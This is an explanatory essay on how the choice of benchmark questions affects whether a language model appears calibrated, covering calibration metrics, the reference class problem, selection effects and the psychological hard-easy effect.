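# How the choice of questions determines whether a language model is calibrated

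## What a calibration figure measures

A language model is a computer program that is trained to continue text with likely words, then trained further to answer people's questions. Its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones, so people who rely on them want an estimate of how likely each answer is to be correct. That estimate, given as a probability, is the model's *confidence*. A model is *calibrated* when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

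Even a model that knows very little can be calibrated if it attaches low confidence to nearly everything. Calibration is still the main standard by which researchers judge language models' confidence, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) observe in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. Researchers usually compute it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and publish a single number. That number describes the model and the questions together, though readers tend to quote it as if it described the model alone.

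### Where the confidence comes from

The simplest way to get a model's confidence is to ask it to state a number along with its answer. For models that reason at length, the timing of the request matters. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) points out that before reasoning, a model can only estimate its chance of solving the question, while afterwards it can judge the particular answer it has produced.

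Researchers can also measure a model's confidence using *token probabilities*. A model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of "C" can serve as the model's confidence in C. For open-ended questions, researchers can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and compare the probabilities of "True" and "False".

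*Repeated sampling* means asking the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the most common answer comes up. Answers with the same meaning count as one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer to a question about the capital of France. If 14 out of 20 runs gave some version of that answer, the confidence would be 70%.

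These methods can give very different results for the same model. Matta and colleagues tried all three on one Qwen reasoning model, using 1,500 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. On a scale where 0 is perfect, repeated sampling gave a calibration error of 0.25, and the other two methods gave 0.70 and 0.78. Anyone who claims that a model is calibrated therefore has to name the method used. The rest of this discussion assumes a fixed method, so that only the questions vary.

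### Calibration over a distribution

Let *D* be the *question distribution*: the collection of questions, with their relative frequencies, over which someone computes the figure. Draw a question *x* from *D*, and let *c(x)* be the model's confidence in its answer. The model is calibrated over *D* if, for every confidence value *p* that it uses,

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\text{answer to } x \text{ is correct}\;\big|\;c(x)=p\big]=p.$$

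In other words, a calibrated model correctly answers a fraction *p* of the questions drawn from *D* that it answers with confidence *p*. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gave the definition in this form for programs that classify images and documents, and its probability is also taken over a distribution of inputs and true labels. People leave out *D* in conversation, but Nakkiran and colleagues remark that the definition "depends crucially on the distribution", and they take *D* to be whichever benchmark they are testing on, such as TriviaQA (trivia) or GSM8K (school mathematics).

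No finite test can check the equation at every value of *p*, since few answers will share exactly the same confidence. Evaluators therefore sort the answers into bins, such as 70–80% and 80–90%, and calculate the accuracy and mean confidence in each. A plot of accuracy against confidence is called a *reliability diagram*. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. Guo and colleagues warn that the plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few questions.

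The *expected calibration error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number and does take the size of the bins into account. It is the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averaged over bins in proportion to their size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_m-\mathrm{conf}_m\big|,$$

where *n* is the number of questions, *n<sub>m</sub>* the number in bin *m*, and acc<sub>m</sub> and conf<sub>m</sub> the accuracy and mean confidence there. Take an invented quiz of ten questions on which a model uses only three confidence values.

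| Confidence | Questions | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% | +0.10 | 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 |
| 50% | 4 | 3 | 75% | −0.25 | 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 |
| 20% | 1 | 0 | 0% | +0.20 | 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.17. On average the model's confidence is 17 percentage points away from the accuracy of its bin.

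Ten questions are far too few for a real test. A model whose 50% answers were right half the time would get at least three out of four right in 5 cases out of 16, so the biggest entry in the table could easily be luck. Chance errors in different bins also don't cancel, because the formula adds up absolute differences, so even a perfectly calibrated model will usually show some ECE on a small test set.

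A cruder figure, the *overconfidence gap*, keeps the sign. It is mean confidence minus accuracy over the whole set, so a negative value means underconfidence. In the quiz the mean confidence is 67% and the accuracy 70%, which makes the gap −3 points. The gap is small only because the model's overconfidence at 90% and 20% offsets its underconfidence at 50%. The ECE can never be smaller than the size of the gap, but it can be much larger. The gap is still useful for seeing which way a model errs. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on the same pictures and found that mean confidence was close to accuracy for the small, older network but well above it for the deeper, more accurate one.

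### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*Discrimination* is how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the absolute level of that confidence. None of these figures measures it. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The quiz has seven right answers and three wrong ones, which make 21 pairs. Counting one for each pair in which the right answer has higher confidence and half for each tie gives 14.5, so the AUROC is 14.5/21, or about 0.69.

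The *Brier score* rewards both calibration and discrimination. It comes from meteorology, where, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained, people had been quarrelling over how to grade forecasts for more than half a century. In its common modern form it is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2,$$

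where *c<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence in answer *i* and *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 90% costs 0.01, and a wrong one at the same confidence costs 0.81. The model in the quiz scores 0.189.

That Brier score has three parts. The uncertainty built into a 70% success rate contributes 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and miscalibration adds 0.034. The score then falls by 0.055 because the model sorted its answers into groups with different accuracies. Two models with the same Brier score may therefore have quite different faults.

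*ConfidenceBench* (2026) ranks fifteen models by Brier score. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of questions right, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score of any model, 0.103. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score of a guesser who always says 25% and is right a quarter of the time. *ConfidenceBench* calls the model with the best Brier score the best calibrated, which is a little loose, since the score also depends on discrimination. The human tester was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, level with the best models, because they knew which answers to doubt. Someone with the same accuracy who said "70.5%" every time would have been calibrated but would have scored about 0.208.

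### The model that always says 70%

Suppose a model is right on a fraction *α* of the questions in *D* and attaches confidence *α* to every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where mean confidence and accuracy are both *α*, so the ECE is zero. Matta and colleagues work through this case. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, states more generally that a predictor that ignores its input and always reports the overall rate is calibrated, as is one that makes the best possible use of its input.

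On the ten-question quiz, the constant model assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is better than that of the model in the table (0 against 0.17), but its AUROC (0.5 against 0.69) and Brier score (0.21 against 0.189) are worse. Because its confidence never varies, it doesn't help a user decide which of the ten answers to check.

On another quiz, the same model still gives 70% confidence for every answer but gets only four in ten right. The ECE is now |0.7 − 0.4| = 0.30. On an easy quiz where the model got nine in ten right, it would be 0.20. In general, if the accuracy on the new set is *β*, the ECE is |*α* − *β*|. No one could have predicted the 0.30 from the ECE of zero on the first quiz.

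Some serious models come fairly close to this behavior, at least under some methods of measurement. When Matta and colleagues asked their Qwen model to state its confidence, or read it from token probabilities, most of the values were near the extremes, and the model was nearly certain of its answers whether they were right or wrong. Its confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, with an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.60. Repeated sampling on the same questions reached 0.825, so the poor separation was partly due to the method. A confidence that hardly varies from question to question can be calibrated only where it happens to match the model's average accuracy, and a change in the mix of questions is enough to break the match.

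### The reference class problem

Philosophers of probability know a general form of this difficulty. People assign a probability to a single case by counting how often something happened in a class of similar cases, called the *reference class*. But any case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies in them differ.

John Venn, the nineteenth-century English logician, illustrated the point with an imaginary Englishman, John Smith, who has consumption and is thinking of moving to Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine Englishmen in ten and benefits nine consumptives in ten. Both statistics can be true, but Smith should stay at home if he goes by the first and move if he goes by the second. He needs the figure for consumptive Englishmen, which neither statistic gives. Hans Reichenbach named this the *reference class problem* in the twentieth century.

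A modern statement looks much like the definition of calibration. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, adapt it from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007). They start with a distribution *D* over cases and some property *F* that a case may have. The problem arises for a case that lies in two classes, *S*<sub>1</sub> and *S*<sub>2</sub>, when neither class contains the other and

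$$\Pr_D[F\mid S_1]\neq\Pr_D[F\mid S_2].$$

Narrowing the reference class helps only up to a point. In Roth and Tolbert's example, an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a customer, Alice, will die within a year. Its records contain no one exactly like her, so it has to include people who differ from her in some way, and the mortality rate it finds depends on which differences it allows. Finite data generally don't determine which class is the right one.

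The same thing happens with an answer from a language model. Someone asks, in Portuguese, about the dose of a medicine, and the model replies with 80% confidence. The question belongs to several groups at once: medical questions, questions in Portuguese, questions with numerical answers, and the questions that person tends to ask. The model's 80% answers could be right 88% of the time on medical questions, 65% of the time on questions in Portuguese, and exactly 80% of the time on a benchmark of English trivia. The published calibration figure would be the one from the trivia benchmark, which doesn't include this question.

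The reference class for calibration at 80% is the set of answers that the model gave at 80% confidence to questions from *D*. Whoever picks the benchmark picks *D*, usually without presenting it as a choice. The claim that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time is therefore incomplete unless it names the collection of questions.

How much the missing words matter depends on the model. A *slice* is any part of the question distribution, such as one subject or one language. If a model's 80% answers were right 80% of the time in every slice, and the same held at every other confidence, reweighting the slices would not change its calibration. The constant model is at the opposite extreme, because its confidence is the same in every slice. Where real models lie between the two has to be measured, and a good ECE on one benchmark is not enough to show it.

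Theory does not guarantee that a model will be calibrated on a particular benchmark. Nakkiran and colleagues propose an explanation for why models that have been through only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, tend to be calibrated under repeated sampling. Roughly, a simple adjustment could lower a miscalibrated model's prediction error, and training should already have found adjustments that easy. But this argument covers a benchmark only if no simple adjustment would lower the error on that benchmark's questions. Such an adjustment might exist even if none would lower the error on the training text as a whole. They assume that the condition holds, and consider it plausible when the benchmark resembles a reasonably large part of the training text.

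## How mixing and selecting questions changes calibration

Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to every answer, and is right on 90% of history questions and 70% of mathematics questions. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. On a test with 20% history and 80% mathematics, the same model with the same confidence in every answer is right 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74% of the time, so it is overconfident by 6 points.

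If *h* is the share of history questions, the overconfidence gap is 10 − 20*h* percentage points. The gap is +10 on a test with only mathematics questions, −10 on a test with only history questions, and zero only when the test has equal numbers of both.

### How errors cancel

Real models vary their confidence, so the calculation has to work at each confidence level separately. Let slice *d* make up a share *α<sub>d</sub>* of the questions, and let the model give confidence *p* to a fraction *q<sub>d</sub>(p)* of its answers there. Write *e<sub>d</sub>(p)* for the error in that slice, meaning *p* minus the accuracy of those answers. The error on the whole mix is then a weighted average:

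$$e(p)=\sum_d w_d(p)\,e_d(p),\qquad w_d(p)=\frac{\alpha_d\,q_d(p)}{\sum_j \alpha_j\,q_j(p)}.$$

The weights depend on the model as well as on the test. If half of a benchmark's questions are about mathematics, but the model rarely gives 95% confidence to anything except history answers, then accuracy in the 95% bin mostly reflects how well the model answers history questions.

A model's overall gap between confidence and accuracy is a weighted average of its gaps on each type of question, so these gaps can cancel only if the model is overconfident on some types and underconfident on others. *ConfidenceBench* found that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question it tested, so no reweighting of them could have brought the model's overall gap to zero. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial reasoning and on recalling exact words from books, but slightly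 underconfident on questions it had no way of knowing the answer to, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. A large enough share of these unknowable questions would have brought its overall gap to zero.

There is also a general inequality. The size of an average is never more than the average of the sizes, so if the bins stay the same,

$$\mathrm{ECE}(D)\;\le\;\sum_d \alpha_d\,\mathrm{ECE}_d .$$

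In the history and mathematics example, each subject has an ECE of 0.10 on its own. The mix has an ECE of 0 when half the questions come from each subject, and 0.06 when there are four mathematics questions for every history question. Pooling subjects can make a model look better calibrated than it is on the average subject, but never worse. The pooled ECE equals the average of the subjects' ECEs only when, within each bin, no two subjects err in opposite directions.

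### Measurements by subject

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that current models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This finding alone doesn't establish how much these errors cancel on an actual benchmark.

In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) measured calibration on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. The ECE was 0.02 on five subjects combined, but it was higher on each of the five alone, and highest on virology, at about 0.07. They also computed the ECE of LLaMA-65B, an older model from Meta, on all 57 subjects. It was lower on the whole benchmark than on most of the individual subjects.

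Part of that difference is the chance error that a small test set adds to the ECE. With 100 questions, ten to a bin, and an accuracy of around 80% in each bin, chance alone would typically produce an ECE of about 0.1. With 10,000 questions it would be about 0.01. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the small MMLU subjects make their curves jagged, but say they found the same cancellation on XNLI, a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences, where the samples were larger. The XNLI result makes the cancellation believable, though the MMLU comparison probably exaggerates its size.

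In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) measured calibration by topic for a newer model, Qwen3-8B. They first corrected its confidence overall, replacing each value with the accuracy of its bin, and then measured the squared error left in each topic. On MMLU the average was 0.011, or roughly 10 percentage points of error, and the worst topic had 0.061, or about 25 points. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the worst topic had 0.436, or about 66 points. Chance inflates these figures too. But when they fitted a correction to each topic and tested it on other questions, the worst PopQA figure fell to 0.090, so most of that error came from the topic rather than chance. On MMLU the same step reduced the worst topic's error from 0.061 to 0.031, but the margins of error make that fall hard to distinguish from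 noise.

Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out within a single topic. Even after the correction by topic, Fedorova and colleagues found an example among the computer security questions that Qwen3-8B answered with 70–80% confidence. Mean confidence was 76.1%, close to the accuracy of 74.7%. When the model seriously considered more than one answer in its written reasoning, it was right only 50.0% of the time, at a mean confidence of 75.6%. In the other 53 cases, it was right 90.6% of the time, at a mean confidence of 76.4%. They chose the example to illustrate the point, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

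Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, come closer to showing how often this happens. They tested twelve language models that had been through only the first stage of training, using four datasets, including MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. They trained a small network to place questions with similar calibration errors near one another, rather than relying on subject labels, and used it to predict where a model would be overconfident or underconfident. They then measured the calibration error in those two regions on questions held back for testing. In 18 of the 48 combinations of model and dataset, the error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than the overall error, and that region contained 41% of the test questions on average. In some other combinations, the model was overconfident nearly everywhere, so there was little underconfidence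 to offset it. In several model families, calibration varied more from one kind of question to another in the larger models than in the smaller ones.

An overall calibration error can also be low because the badly calibrated slice is small. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) examines a program that predicts, early in an AI agent's work on a task, whether the agent will succeed. After an adjustment for the overall success rate, the pooled errors were 0.017 for predictions of success and 0.042 for predictions of failure. Three cells in the breakdown had errors between 0.105 and 0.142, but the pooled errors were lower because many other cells had smaller errors.

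*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) recommends computing the calibration error in each domain and averaging the domains equally, so that easy domains with many questions don't dominate. This stops overconfidence in one domain from canceling underconfidence in another, but the two can still cancel within a domain. Equal weights are also still a choice of question distribution, and they don't help a user who asks only about mathematics.

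### The selection formula

People also change a question distribution by throwing questions away. Suppose someone goes through a model's answers and keeps only some of them. Write *R* for a right answer, *W* for a wrong one and *K* for the event that the selector keeps it. Among answers with confidence *p*, Bayes' rule gives

$$\Pr(R\mid K,p)=\frac{\Pr(K\mid R,p)\Pr(R\mid p)}{\Pr(K\mid p)},\qquad
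\Pr(W\mid K,p)=\frac{\Pr(K\mid W,p)\Pr(W\mid p)}{\Pr(K\mid p)}.$$

Dividing the left-hand equation by the right-hand one removes the common denominator and leaves the *selection formula*:

$$\frac{\Pr(R\mid K,p)}{\Pr(W\mid K,p)}=\frac{\Pr(R\mid p)}{\Pr(W\mid p)}\times\frac{\Pr(K\mid R,p)}{\Pr(K\mid W,p)}.$$

After selection, the odds that an answer is correct equal the odds before selection times the selector's probability of keeping a correct answer divided by its probability of keeping a wrong one.

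Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 80% confidence and is calibrated, so 800 are right and 200 are wrong. The odds of a right answer are 4 to 1. A selector that is four times as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one might keep all 200 wrong answers and 200 of the right ones. The odds are now 4 × ¼ = 1, so only half of the selected answers are right, although the model gave them with 80% confidence. The same selector has a different effect at other confidence levels.

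| Confidence (calibrated before selection) | Odds before | Odds after | Accuracy after | Overconfidence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 20% | 30 |
| 67% | 2 | 0.5 | 33% | 33 |
| 80% | 4 | 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.25 | 69% | 21 |
| 99% | 99 | 24.75 | 96% | 3 |

Accuracy falls most for answers with mid-range confidence and hardly changes for near-certain ones. Only the ratio between the shares of wrong and right answers kept matters, so a selector who kept 4% of the wrong answers and 1% of the right ones would produce the same table. A selector who kept right answers four times as often as wrong ones would make the model look underconfident. At 80% confidence, the odds of a correct answer would rise from 4 to 16, and accuracy would rise to 94%.

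### When calibration survives selection

If the selector is equally likely to keep right and wrong answers at a given confidence, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay as they were. A calibrated model therefore remains calibrated when, at every confidence level *p* that it uses,

$$\Pr(K\mid R,p)=\Pr(K\mid W,p).$$

Selection by confidence alone meets this condition, because two answers with the same confidence have the same chance of being kept, whether or not they are right. For example, a selector might keep every answer above 90% confidence and discard the rest, or keep a tenth of the answers at 60% and half of those at 70%.

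*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes that auditors sort a model's outputs into bands by stated confidence and have people check a representative sample from each band. Within a band, right and wrong answers are equally likely to be sampled, so the sample gives an unbiased estimate of the band's accuracy. Averaging these estimates, weighted by band size, gives an estimate of the accuracy of all the outputs. The method doesn't require calibrated confidence, which matters because all eight models tested on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark that includes images, were overconfident on average. Even Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident by 10.1 points.

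Selecting questions by confidence does change the ECE of a model that is already miscalibrated, because it changes how many answers fall in each bin. The ten-question quiz described earlier had an ECE of 0.17. Dropping its four answers at 50% confidence, where the calibration error was largest, would lower the ECE to about 0.12 without changing the accuracy at 90% or 20% confidence.

Selection affects discrimination in almost the opposite way from calibration. Selecting questions only by correctness doesn't change the distribution of confidence among right answers or among wrong answers, so the expected AUROC stays the same, although calibration may be ruined. Selecting by confidence leaves a calibrated model calibrated but usually changes the AUROC. If only one confidence level is kept, the AUROC is 0.5.

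The condition can be hard to check when data are missing. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to state their confidence on 1,500 MMLU questions, and GPT-oss-120B gave a readable number on only 520. Its accuracy was 89.6% on those 520 and 90.0% on the rest, so right and wrong answers were about equally likely to lack a confidence. But the condition has to hold at each confidence level, which can't be checked without knowing what confidence the model would have stated on the missing answers. The share of missing values also ranged from 59% in natural science to 74% in factual recall, so the retained questions had a different mix of subjects from the full set.

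Changing the mix of subjects is a kind of selection. In the opening example, right answers are more likely than wrong ones to come from history. If we keep all 100 mathematics questions but only a quarter of the 100 history questions, we therefore keep 57.8% of the right answers and 81.25% of the wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates is 0.71, so the odds of a right answer fall from 4 to 2.85 and accuracy falls to 74%, as before. Selecting only by subject has this effect because, for this model, the subject carries information about correctness that the confidence leaves out.

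### The subset of wrong answers

Matta and colleagues use selection to argue that calibration is a property of a model and a distribution together. They take a confidence function that is calibrated over *D* and keep only the questions that the model answers wrongly. Accuracy is then zero in every bin, so each bin's calibration error equals its mean confidence. The overall calibration error, which was zero on *D*, is therefore positive on this subset if any bin has a mean confidence above zero.

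The argument is valid. It is the case of the selection formula where the selector never keeps a right answer, so the odds of a right answer drop to zero whatever they were before. But the same argument would make nearly any forecaster look overconfident. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is forecasting as well as anyone can, yet they are overconfident by 50 points on the tosses that land tails. To be calibrated on its wrong answers alone, a model would have to give every one of them 0% confidence, and to be calibrated on its right answers alone, it would have to give them all 100%. Doing both would require separating right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Judging a model's calibration only on its wrong answers is the same mistake as judging a weather forecaster's only on the days when it stayed dry.

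Calibration at any confidence below 100% depends on errors cancelling out. When a calibrated model says 80%, it is underconfident by 20 points on the answers that turn out right and overconfident by 80 points on the ones that turn out wrong. These errors balance because right answers are four times as common. That cancellation is not a fault in the model, but the cancellation between history and mathematics is, because anyone can tell a history question from a mathematics question before knowing whether the answer is right. The model could have said 90% on one and 70% on the other.

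Kobalczyk and van der Schaar distinguish ordinary calibration, which averages the error over all questions with the same confidence, from their own measure, which is the difference between confidence and the chance of being right on each question. If that difference is zero for every question, the model stays calibrated on any subset selected by looking only at the questions, because each question with confidence *p* still has a chance *p* of a right answer. Selecting questions by whether the model answered them correctly can make even this ideal model miscalibrated. So miscalibration on mathematics questions shows that the model's confidence leaves out something it could have used, while miscalibration on only the questions it got wrong shows nothing about the model.

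Matta and colleagues also remark that a model may be badly miscalibrated on subsets of *D* selected by topic, difficulty or domain. This is the more useful claim, but the example of the wrong answers doesn't establish it. Whether a particular model is miscalibrated on a particular topic depends on the model, so it has to be measured, as it was on MMLU and PopQA.

The two kinds of selection can be hard to tell apart. If a model gives the same answer every time, a list of question numbers could contain exactly the questions it gets wrong, without any reference to correctness. The kind of selection depends on the information used to make the list. An evaluator who examines hundreds of slices after seeing the results, then reports the worst, has partly selected by outcome, and would find some slices that look badly calibrated even if the model were perfectly calibrated. Kobalczyk and van der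 Schaar guard against this by finding their regions with one set of questions and measuring the error on another.

An evaluator can measure a question's difficulty with or without using models' answers. The question's school grade, or the number of steps in a calculation, can be seen without running any model. The share of models that get the question wrong depends on their answers, so if the model being tested is one of them, or resembles them, choosing "hard" questions by that share keeps a larger fraction of its wrong answers than of its right ones.

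## Why hard questions show overconfidence and easy ones underconfidence

People and language models tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists call this the *hard-easy effect*. They usually measure the difficulty of a set of questions by the share answered correctly.

The effect appears whenever a model's confidence changes less than its accuracy from one set of questions to another. For example, a model's mean confidence on any set might be 45% plus 0.4 times its accuracy there. If it gets 75% of a set right, its mean confidence is 45% + 30% = 75%, equal to its accuracy. On a harder set, where it gets 55% right, its confidence falls only to 67%, so it is overconfident by 12 points. On an easier set, where it gets 95% right, its confidence rises only to 83%, so it is underconfident by 12 points.

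### A model with a noisy sense of difficulty

A model's confidence can differ less than its accuracy between easy and hard questions even when the model makes the best use of the information it has. Suppose half of all questions are easy for a model, which answers 90% of them correctly, and half are hard, of which it answers 50% correctly. The model can only estimate whether a question is easy or hard, and its estimate is correct 75% of the time, whether or not its answer is right.

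Of the questions that seem easy, three quarters really are, so the model is right on 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80% of them. The same calculation gives 60% for the questions that seem hard. If the model is 80% confident in its answers to the first group and 60% confident in its answers to the second, it is perfectly calibrated on the whole collection.

An evaluator who knows the true difficulty splits the collection into two tests. On the easy test, the model's mean confidence is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%, but it gets 90% right. On the hard test, its mean confidence is 65%, but it gets only 50% right. The size of these gaps depends on how well the model recognizes difficulty.

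| How often the impression is correct | Mean confidence, easy test (90% right) | Mean confidence, hard test (50% right) | Gap on easy test, in points | Gap on hard test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 70% | 70% | −20 | +20 |
| 75% | 75% | 65% | −15 | +15 |
| 90% | 83% | 57% | −7 | +7 |
| 100% | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In every row the model is calibrated on the full collection, but it would look overconfident on the hard test alone and underconfident on the easy test alone. Its actual problem in the first three rows is that it lacks information about which questions are hard.

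### Chosen questions and random questions

Psychologists argued for decades about whether something similar explains overconfidence in people. In their standard experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and state a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100% (certainty). Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff drew attention to the hard-easy effect in 1977. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) reports that Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found overconfidence when people got fewer than about 75% of the questions right, and underconfidence above that level. In one of their experiments, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and were right 53% of the time with a mean confidence of 68%.

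Many psychologists have attributed the overconfidence to flawed reasoning, such as searching memory only for evidence that supports an answer already chosen, but Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attributed it to the choice of questions. Someone who has to say whether Solingen or Heidelberg has more inhabitants probably doesn't know either figure, so they look for a clue, such as whether each city has a soccer team in the top German league. In pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants where only one city had such a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who has learned this from experience can answer with 91% confidence and be right 91% of the time, as long as the pairs are typical.

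Quiz questions usually aren't typical of the questions people face in daily life. A quiz writer is more likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which nearly everyone gets wrong, than whether Berlin or Rome is. On a quiz full of questions like the New York one, people's usual clues mislead them more often, but their confidence stays about the same.

To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues needed questions that nobody had picked for being interesting. They listed all 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, drew 25 at random, and asked 80 students at the University of Konstanz which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. A second experiment used 97 new students and 21 newly drawn cities, which made 210 pairs.

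| Experiment and questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, general knowledge | 52.9% | 66.7% | +13.8 |
| First, random city pairs | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Second, general knowledge | 56.2% | 71.6% | +15.4 |
| Second, random city pairs | 75.3% | 78.1% | +2.8 |

Random sampling removed most of the overconfidence. In the first experiment, students who said they were certain were right 72.4% of the time on general knowledge and 90.8% on the cities. Warning them about overconfidence made no difference, and offering a prize for the best performance slightly raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

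In the second experiment, the half of the students who could use the whole scale from 0% to 100% were still overconfident by 3.7 points on the city pairs. This is three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

After every 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had got right. In the first experiment, their estimates for the general knowledge questions were only about one answer too low, although their confidence in single answers had been far too high. Gigerenzer and colleagues explain this by a change of reference class. People think of cities when they answer a question about two cities, but when they estimate their score they think of earlier quizzes, which they remember as tricky.

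On the city pairs, however, the estimates were about nine answers too low. Accuracy was 19 points higher there than on general knowledge, but the estimated scores were only about 3 points higher and mean confidence 4 points higher. Like confidence, the estimates therefore rose less than accuracy, but they started from a lower level. Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* also reports that people overestimate their performance on difficult tasks and underestimate it on easy ones.

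### Selection or difficulty

The general-knowledge questions in the city experiment were much harder than the city pairs. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the hard-easy effect alone might therefore explain why only the general-knowledge questions produced overconfidence. They also asked people about American states and, according to Juslin and colleagues, found overconfidence on questions about population (68% correct), voting rate (51%) and education level (49%). In *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996), Brenner, Koehler and colleagues argued that the selection of questions can't explain overconfidence and that sampling them randomly doesn't eliminate it.

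Gigerenzer and colleagues had picked 50 city pairs that were as hard for the students as the 50 general-knowledge questions, and the students were just as overconfident on those pairs. This rules out the subject matter as the cause, but it doesn't separate selection from difficulty. Picking pairs because many students got them wrong is selection by outcome, and the selection formula implies that it would make even a calibrated group look overconfident.

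Better evidence came from comparing random samples of hard questions with hard questions chosen in other ways. Peter Juslin and colleagues collected 95 sets of results on selected questions and 35 on *representative* ones, meaning questions sampled at random from a defined class, such as all the countries in the world. Mean confidence was 73% in both groups, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the representative ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. Juslin had already reported near-zero overconfidence on representative questions in 1994, and had blamed the usual overconfidence on the way experimenters informally pick questions from almanacs.

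The review then took only the sets with accuracy below 70% and matched selected sets to representative ones with the same accuracy, so both groups averaged 65% correct. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 points on the 29 selected sets and by 5 points on the 12 representative ones, with a margin of error of 2 points on each. Each side was therefore partly right, because hard questions drawn at random still produced overconfidence, but only about half as much as equally hard questions that someone had chosen. The real difference may be larger, because the review counted a set as selected whenever a study didn't describe its sampling, and some of those sets may have been close to random.

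Difficulty doesn't always produce the effect, either. Gigerenzer and colleagues point to a 1987 experiment by Ronis and Yates in which people did better on general-knowledge questions than at predicting basketball games, yet were more overconfident on the questions. Nobody could have chosen the games for their surprising results, because they hadn't been played yet. In an experiment by Keren, people identified letters shown for a shorter or longer time. They got 63.5% right with the short display and 77.2% with the long one, and showed no significant overconfidence with either.

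### Noise and the ends of the scale

A third explanation is random error in people's judgments. In 1994 Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that such error can create the appearance of overconfidence even without biased reasoning or tricky questions. A person's stated confidence is partly their real judgment and partly error. Very high values are more likely than others to contain an upward error, so answers given with very high confidence are right less often than stated. Sorting by accuracy instead of confidence makes confidence look too low where accuracy is high and too high where it is low, as in the invented example above. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

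Juslin and colleagues describe two ways in which the usual measurements exaggerate the effect, one of which comes from the ends of the confidence scale. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, so someone who knows every answer can only err by stating confidence below 100%, which looks like underconfidence, and someone who guesses every answer can only err by stating confidence above 50%, which looks like overconfidence. This weakens the evidence from the American states, because people who are right only 49% of the time can't be underconfident on this scale.

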